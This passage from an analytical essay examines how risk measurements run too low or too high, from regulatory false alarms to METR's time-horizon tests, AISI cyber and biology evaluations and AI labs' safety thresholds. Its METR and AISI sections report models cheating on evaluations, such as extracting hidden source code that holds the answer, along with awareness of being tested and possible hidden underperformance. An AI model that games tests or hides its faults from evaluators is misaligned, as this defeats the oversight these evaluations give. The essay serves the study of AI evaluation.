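| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
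| Action against one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three confirmed false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

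The figures do not support such a firm conclusion. Among the alleged false alarms where the risk itself has been clearly settled, 28 were real dangers and four were not. But if all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms to 28 real dangers. The definition also helps keep the count of false alarms low, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. And it leaves out harmful reactions that no regulator ordered. Vaccination rates fell in Britain after the MMR scare, but the scare does not count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

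Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers also labelled risks "real" too easily. He argues that in some cases they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or took a statistical association as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

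They have a better argument that does not rely on the count. People who assess a technology often have an interest in it, and they usually treat unidentified risks as zero. This lowers their estimates, as it did when the ozone models left out the reactions on polar clouds. Agencies also have reasons not to admit a danger, since doing so creates pressure to act and invites a challenge from industry. These incentives make underestimates more likely, though officials who expect blame for a disaster have the opposite incentive, as Ford's decision suggests.

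Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false alarms may do less lasting harm because people can discover them quickly. That was true of swine flu, since the feared epidemic did not appear within a year. It was less true of food irradiation. The US government withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

A more basic problem is that the first study started from known harms and the second from alleged mistakes, so neither can show what share of all warnings proves right. Maynard made this objection to the 2001 study, writing that there was "no way of knowing" how often regulators get things right. He gave the example of drugs that companies abandon after a worrying laboratory test. Some might have been safe, but nobody will find out. The same objection applies to the oil spill, Challenger and Covid-19, which investigators studied closely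 because they ended in disaster. Those cases can show how a low estimate delays a response, but not how often this happens or how many equally worrying warnings came to nothing.

To measure that, someone would have to record every warning when officials receive it and then track the outcome. Even then, successful prevention would be hard to tell from a false alarm. The list of 88 alleged false alarms includes the destruction of the ozone layer. A 1994 book had dismissed that threat as exaggerated, seven years after governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible.

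## How tests of AI capability can read too low: METR's task-length measurements

Nobody has tracked every warning about AI to see how it turned out, but METR's time horizons allow comparison of what AI models released since 2019 can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of these results with helping to build support for slowing AI development. A time horizon does not measure danger directly, but a model that can finish longer tasks could do more of the work of AI research, or of an attack, without a person's help.

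### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and times them, usually for about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

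A model then attempts each task six times inside a scaffold. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model's own working time does not count. What matters is how its success rate p falls as the human time t rises. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how steeply its success falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

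*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.56. It predicts that GPT-5 would complete 25% of nine-hour tasks and 16% of 18-hour ones. The curve describes an average over tasks that differ a good deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

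| Model | METR's report | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | |

The Codex figures come from METR's evaluation of that model. METR's David Rein discussed the Opus 4.5 figure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its task suite in January 2026. METR (2026) then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most stayed within their earlier intervals. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5's estimate rose to about three hours. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that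 had affected its results.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time for task length at about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) said the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

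METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference in how long people take would make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If the horizons are 2.3 times too low and double every four months, a model will reach a given horizon almost five months before the test shows it. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger testers, a bias that remains unchecked.

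Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal steps on METR's chart do not always mean equal gains in ability. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour is only slightly harder for AI models than one that takes two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

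### When the hardest tasks are too easy

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The tasks used in its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the interval for its horizon stretched to 66 hours. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

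On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a task length of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR labelled its figure as a lower bound, whereas the government's flow-rate group, which had faced a similar limit in the Gulf, called a range built mostly from minimums its "best estimate".

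OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a further problem in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
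|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard them | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 h | |

With a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours represents about 10.6 months of progress (4 × log₂(71 ÷ 11.3)), and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours represents more than 18 months. The standard method underestimates the model's ability if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success overestimates it, because finding the answer doesn't show that the model can do the work, although it does show some skill at finding holes in a computer system. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

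METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A more exact estimate of the time horizon would probably have changed that judgement only if it had been near the top of the range. But some of the other evidence came from OpenAI, which also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

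METR's next update came on 20 November, more than six months after it had added Mythos Preview. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they tripled in that time, but the chart could not show it. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

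### Testers on a budget

Long tasks are expensive to run, so testers have a reason to leave them out. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated the effect of these omissions. He assumed that time horizons double every seven months, and he estimated from METR's data that a task that takes people twice as long costs about twice as much to run. In his simulation, an ideal evaluation covers the full range of difficulty, from tasks the model solves 90% of the time to tasks it solves 10% of the time. Simulated testers who cannot afford the full range drop the hardest tasks first.

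Bova set the danger threshold at a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. That is 12 days around the clock (he rounds it to two weeks), or more than seven 40-hour working weeks. He then compared METR's logistic curve with a weighted benchmark score as ways to detect when a model crosses the threshold. The weighted score adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, and Bova considers it close to how most testers work.

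A weighted score can fail to raise an alarm if testers drop the hardest levels and keep the old alarm threshold. For example, a test might have five levels with weights of 1 to 5, and a model at the danger threshold might solve 85%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 15% of the tasks at each level. Its score is 0.85 + 1.4 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.75 = 5.7, so the testers set the alarm at 5.7. They then drop levels 4 and 5 to save money. The same model now scores 3.75, and even a perfect model could score only 6. If each new model does as well at every level as its predecessor did one level lower, the alarm goes off three models late. If the testers also drop level 3, the highest possible score is 3, so the alarm never goes off.

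The simulation gave the same result. The weighted score detected the crossing well with close to a full budget, but as the budget shrank it detected the crossing later and more often missed it through 2030. The logistic estimate remained accurate even after large budget cuts, because the curve extrapolates from results on easier tasks to the point where success would fall to 50%. Bova therefore recommends that testers record the difficulty of each task and use METR's method where they can.

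Two of his assumptions help the logistic estimate. The simulated models' results follow exactly the kind of curve being fitted, and the range of task lengths moves up as models improve. For a model at the 291-hour threshold whose curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, the ideal evaluation would include tasks from about 20 hours to about 4,300 hours, or roughly two working years. The longest tasks cost so much that a 90% budget cut would remove only those above about 450 hours, leaving tasks on both sides of the threshold. Before November, METR's suite had hardly any tasks as long as 20 hours.

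METR's method can make up for missing tasks well above the threshold, but probably not for a suite that stops far below it. Suppose METR had given its five longest tasks to a model at Bova's threshold, and that each took people 16 hours. If the model's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would succeed 91% of the time, and a model with half its horizon would succeed 86% of the time. With six runs per task, that is about 27 successes out of 30 against 26, and a single faulty task would affect six of those runs. The estimated horizon also depends heavily on the slope, which Bova found to be "quite variable" in METR's data. If success falls off 40% more steeply than it did for GPT-5, a 91% success rate on 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of 127 hours instead of 291.

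### Weak elicitation, late access and models that recognise tests

Before a full test, METR tries a new model on a small set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts about 1,000 runs, checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, and reviews suspected cheating by hand. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. Testers with only a few days must skip some of this work, and a poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, as GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows showed. In August 2026 METR had still not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

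From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic with access to results from unreleased models, which outsiders rarely get. In its 5 November report, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

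Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

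In this case, a commitment may depend on the number. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, earlier access to the unreleased models might have revealed this sooner. Others cannot easily check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR estimated the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times.

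A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since testers who catch obvious faults would probably catch worse ones too. But it said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

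The way METR measures task length can also make a model's horizon too low. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, so a task that several people failed can count as short. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

### Why the same tests can read too high

METR times people who come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and it expects that someone familiar with the project would finish sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore match much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

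The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program can score every task, that none requires a model to work with others, and that few punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR accepts much of this description. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far for dangers where success is easy to check. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, and AISI's cyber tests use that fact.

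Developers could also train models on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many of the tasks are public and that companies could buy or generate similar training material. The essay shows that this would be easy, but it doesn't establish how much such training has raised any company's score. Leaked answers raise scores more directly, which is why METR reviews runs for cheating.

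The 50% success threshold makes a model look more dependable than it is. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who wants to replace an employee, though even 80% may be too low a success rate for that. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its horizon, and further attempts would not have helped with those.

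Data from real work suggest that the benchmark overstates what models can do in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

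Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for faulty tasks and tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times as fast. This explains some of the gap but leaves at least a factor of three. Naam also argues that models improve much more slowly at real work than on the benchmark.

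OpenAI's percentages only partly support him. A logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, taking the middle of each range of task lengths, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie far below the lengths OpenAI reported. Still, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones. METR's chart would not have shown this difference, because its 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

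METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. People spend about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real gains. Estimates of the pace of progress may have the same weakness. The index behind METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might overstate the real gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes a similar point about its own evidence of faster progress since 2024.

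A high reading can therefore cause a false alarm about automated research, and a low one can delay the response to a different danger. Many of these errors also don't show in the headline number. METR's intervals reflect the limited number of tasks and runs, but no interval can account for a type of work the suite leaves out.

### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, included a curve that reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year. When METR reported 25 minutes for GPT-5 at that success rate, a commenter on tdo's note called it strong evidence against the curve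 and could not see how any model that year would do eight times better. No model did so in 2025, but Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The curve was a few months too early, and the commenter would have been badly wrong to predict the same for 2026. The scenario also had models doing tasks that take people months by late 2026, and nothing in OpenAI's or Google's data comes close to that.

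Most of the forecasting errors in 2026 were underestimates. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR estimated a factor of about 1.9 for Anthropic, though this estimate covers only one company and has a wide uncertainty interval.

In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then stood at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. Cotra allowed for faster growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the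 12-hour figure literally. In May Mythos Preview passed 15 hours. METR's measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, so METR could not show whether a model had passed her 24-hour median until it added longer tasks.

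## Danger thresholds for biology and cyberattack, 2024–2026

A measurement such as METR's changes what a developer does only if someone has decided what to do about each result. AI companies record these decisions in safety frameworks, which match safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can help people make dangerous weapons, the company has to add stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

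Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use them | Keep or improve its existing safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests and answers |
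| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help expert-backed teams cause far more harm than Covid-19 did | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on early detection |
| Sabotage | Act inside an AI company, for example, in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely | Monitor its models and report on their abilities and tendencies |
| Automated research | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Strengthen security, log all critical development work and seek outside review |

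None of the four covers cyberattack.

### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, so a framework needs a rule for uncertain cases. It can require precautions only when tests show the ability, or whenever tests fail to rule it out. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model with ordinary safeguards. Boisjoly thought those who wanted to launch Challenger should have borne the same burden.

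Suppose testers know only that a model's true ability lies between their reading and k times their reading. If they wait for proof that the model has reached the danger threshold T, they add safeguards when the reading reaches T. If they add safeguards as soon as they can't rule out that the model has reached T, they do so when the reading reaches T ÷ k. With the numbers from the leaking pipe example, this second rule brings in safeguards eight months earlier. That removes eight months of detection lag if the true ability was four times the reading, but if the reading was accurate, the safeguards came eight months before they were needed.

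The rule requires some idea of k. In the October 2024 entry of its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold with its current methods. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though the company thought the risk of a seriously low result was small. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because rushed testers draw out less of what a model can do. Better tests reduce k, but a longer interval leaves more time for a model to improve unnoticed.

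### Two estimates of cyber progress, both overtaken

In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The chapter on AI agents called this "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, which means the length was growing at least that fast. That qualification was missing from the executive summary and from the UK government's announcement, which said "roughly doubling every eight months". Someone who read only the summary could easily have mistaken a minimum speed for a best estimate, as readers of the flow-rate group's first range did in the Gulf.

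AISI's next estimate, in February 2026, was 4.7 months. The effect on a plan is large:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time for one-hour tasks to become eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 24 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 14 months |

A hospital that planned to replace its vulnerable computers before AI models could complete eight-hour tasks would have thought it had two years, but it had only 14 months. By the end of those two years, models would be completing tasks more than 32 hours long.

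The December report's eight-month estimate used results going back to early 2023, while the February estimate started in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Eight months may have been about right for the longer period but a poor guide to 2026. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on a single model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

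AISI made the February estimate internally and published it in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* For about three months, the institute had a figure that implied twice as much annual growth as the one on the government's website. Outsiders could not correct their plans during that time, just as they could not check SAGE's doubling time in March 2020.

When AISI published the 4.7-month figure, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much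 text the model could process.

### How much of the error came from the test budget

That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept it low so that it could compare new models with old ones, and said that this understated what the best models could do. The low limit had mattered little for older models. AISI explained in an earlier post that many of them soon got stuck, so a higher limit added cost without adding successes.

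Newer models make better use of the extra text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit to 50 million tokens and measured the 80% time horizon again. For the best models, it rose from about two hours to about 14, so k is 7. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon measured under the smaller limit would have taken another 13 months to reach 14 hours (4.7 × log₂ 7).

Knowing that k is 7 today would not fully solve the problem, because k has been growing. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For example, a quantity that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if its trend were 60% steeper, growing about 17-fold a year instead of 5.9-fold. AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. A fixed token budget therefore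 runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine whether a model is approaching a threshold.

Evaluations can also overstate risk. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. A budget of 50 million tokens also costs money, so results at that budget are more relevant to well-funded attackers than to casual ones, at least until prices fall.

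### A simulated network attack

Short tasks test separate skills, but a real attacker has to combine many of them. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model in the table had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | AISI's report | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
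|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which makes the first jump look less abrupt. A score that counted only finished attacks would have stayed at zero while models got halfway through, then risen suddenly.

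Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at this test. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would lead by at least three completions about 18% of the time. Results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed it and the newer one did in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name and came out within about a month of each other, so a test of one version can be out of date before the developer announces another model.

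The simulations are also easier than many real targets. The models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. Many organisations have weak defences, so the results were still a reason to act.

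### Restricted releases

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the day it announced the model, 7 April 2026, instead of offering it to the public. It also announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival labs and other companies. AISI had tested the model before its release. Anthropic responded to the danger even though its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold that required any of these measures.

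OpenAI's framework does have cyber thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", the first time it had done so for cyberattack, and called this a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the "Critical" classification on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

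OpenAI imposed the stricter controls 25 days before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. A rule that required proof would have delayed them by another 25 days. OpenAI's models went from the first "High" to the first "Critical" in seven months, and this pace was the larger surprise.

The delay gained from a restricted release depends on how quickly other developers catch up. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on the 32-step test within weeks. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the narrower gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Once an open model is released, users can easily remove its safeguards, and the developer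 cannot recall it.

AISI's low estimates probably did not delay either company, because both acted on what they found in particular models, not on the trend. The trend mattered more to network defenders who need months to replace equipment. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, and says it tracks the trend to help governments prepare. A correct figure in December would have given defenders a reason to hurry. But AISI did not tie any action to the figure, and much of its advice, such as installing security updates and keeping good logs, was already worth following even at the slower pace AISI had estimated.

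### Biology: help on paper and help in the laboratory

In biology it is much less clear that early estimates were low. Two 2024 studies, one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Neither found a significant advantage for those with the model. Both tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work, and used models that are now old. Even if a later model gives much more help, their results may have been correct for the models they tested.

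In December 2025, AISI reported much larger effects on written tasks. Non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates is smaller than this ratio of odds. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with only the internet, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 in 100 succeeded with a model. AISI also found that models scored up to 90% higher than experts with doctorates on questions about experiments that had gone wrong.

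A good protocol is of limited use to someone who cannot carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped novices in a real lab in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no lab experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biology questions, were off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without staff help on five tasks that represented the skills needed to produce a virus. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

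Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on one task, growing cells. In that group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap on that task was statistically significant.

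Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got, since so few finished. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

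### What 153 people can show

The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a modest hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling. Very large average effects are therefore unlikely for these people and models, but the models may still have helped.

The researchers had planned for more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group. For a 1.4-fold rise, it would need well over a thousand.

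These forecasts are a rare case in which AI experts wrote down their expectations before a test of danger. Both groups did much worse than predicted, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was. But their predicted ratio of 27% to 12%, or 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so they may or may not have been wrong about how much AI would help.

Other features of the trial could make its result understate or overstate the real danger. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. People with more practice might get more help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, advantages that a novice working alone would not have. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer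 and ask better questions.

AISI's laboratory studies appear more worrying. AISI reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The government went further in its announcement, saying that such work "would previously have been out of reach". Supporting that claim requires a comparison with people who had no AI, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues some people succeeded with only the internet. The trial also found no link between how much people used the models and whether they managed to grow cells. The link in AISI's studies may have arisen because more determined participants asked more questions.

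The trial's largest limitation is that developers had released more powerful models by the time its results were published. It began on 26 June 2025, and the results came out almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. A longer or larger trial would give a more precise result, but the models it tested would be even further out of date. One partial solution is to run smaller trials continuously with the same tasks, so that researchers can add new models and compare each with the last.

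### What acting on doubt cost, and what it bought

Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for biology, known as ASL-3, in May 2025, a month before the trial started, though it had not shown that its models crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. In July, OpenAI also acted as a precaution, releasing its ChatGPT agent under the "High" safeguards for biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

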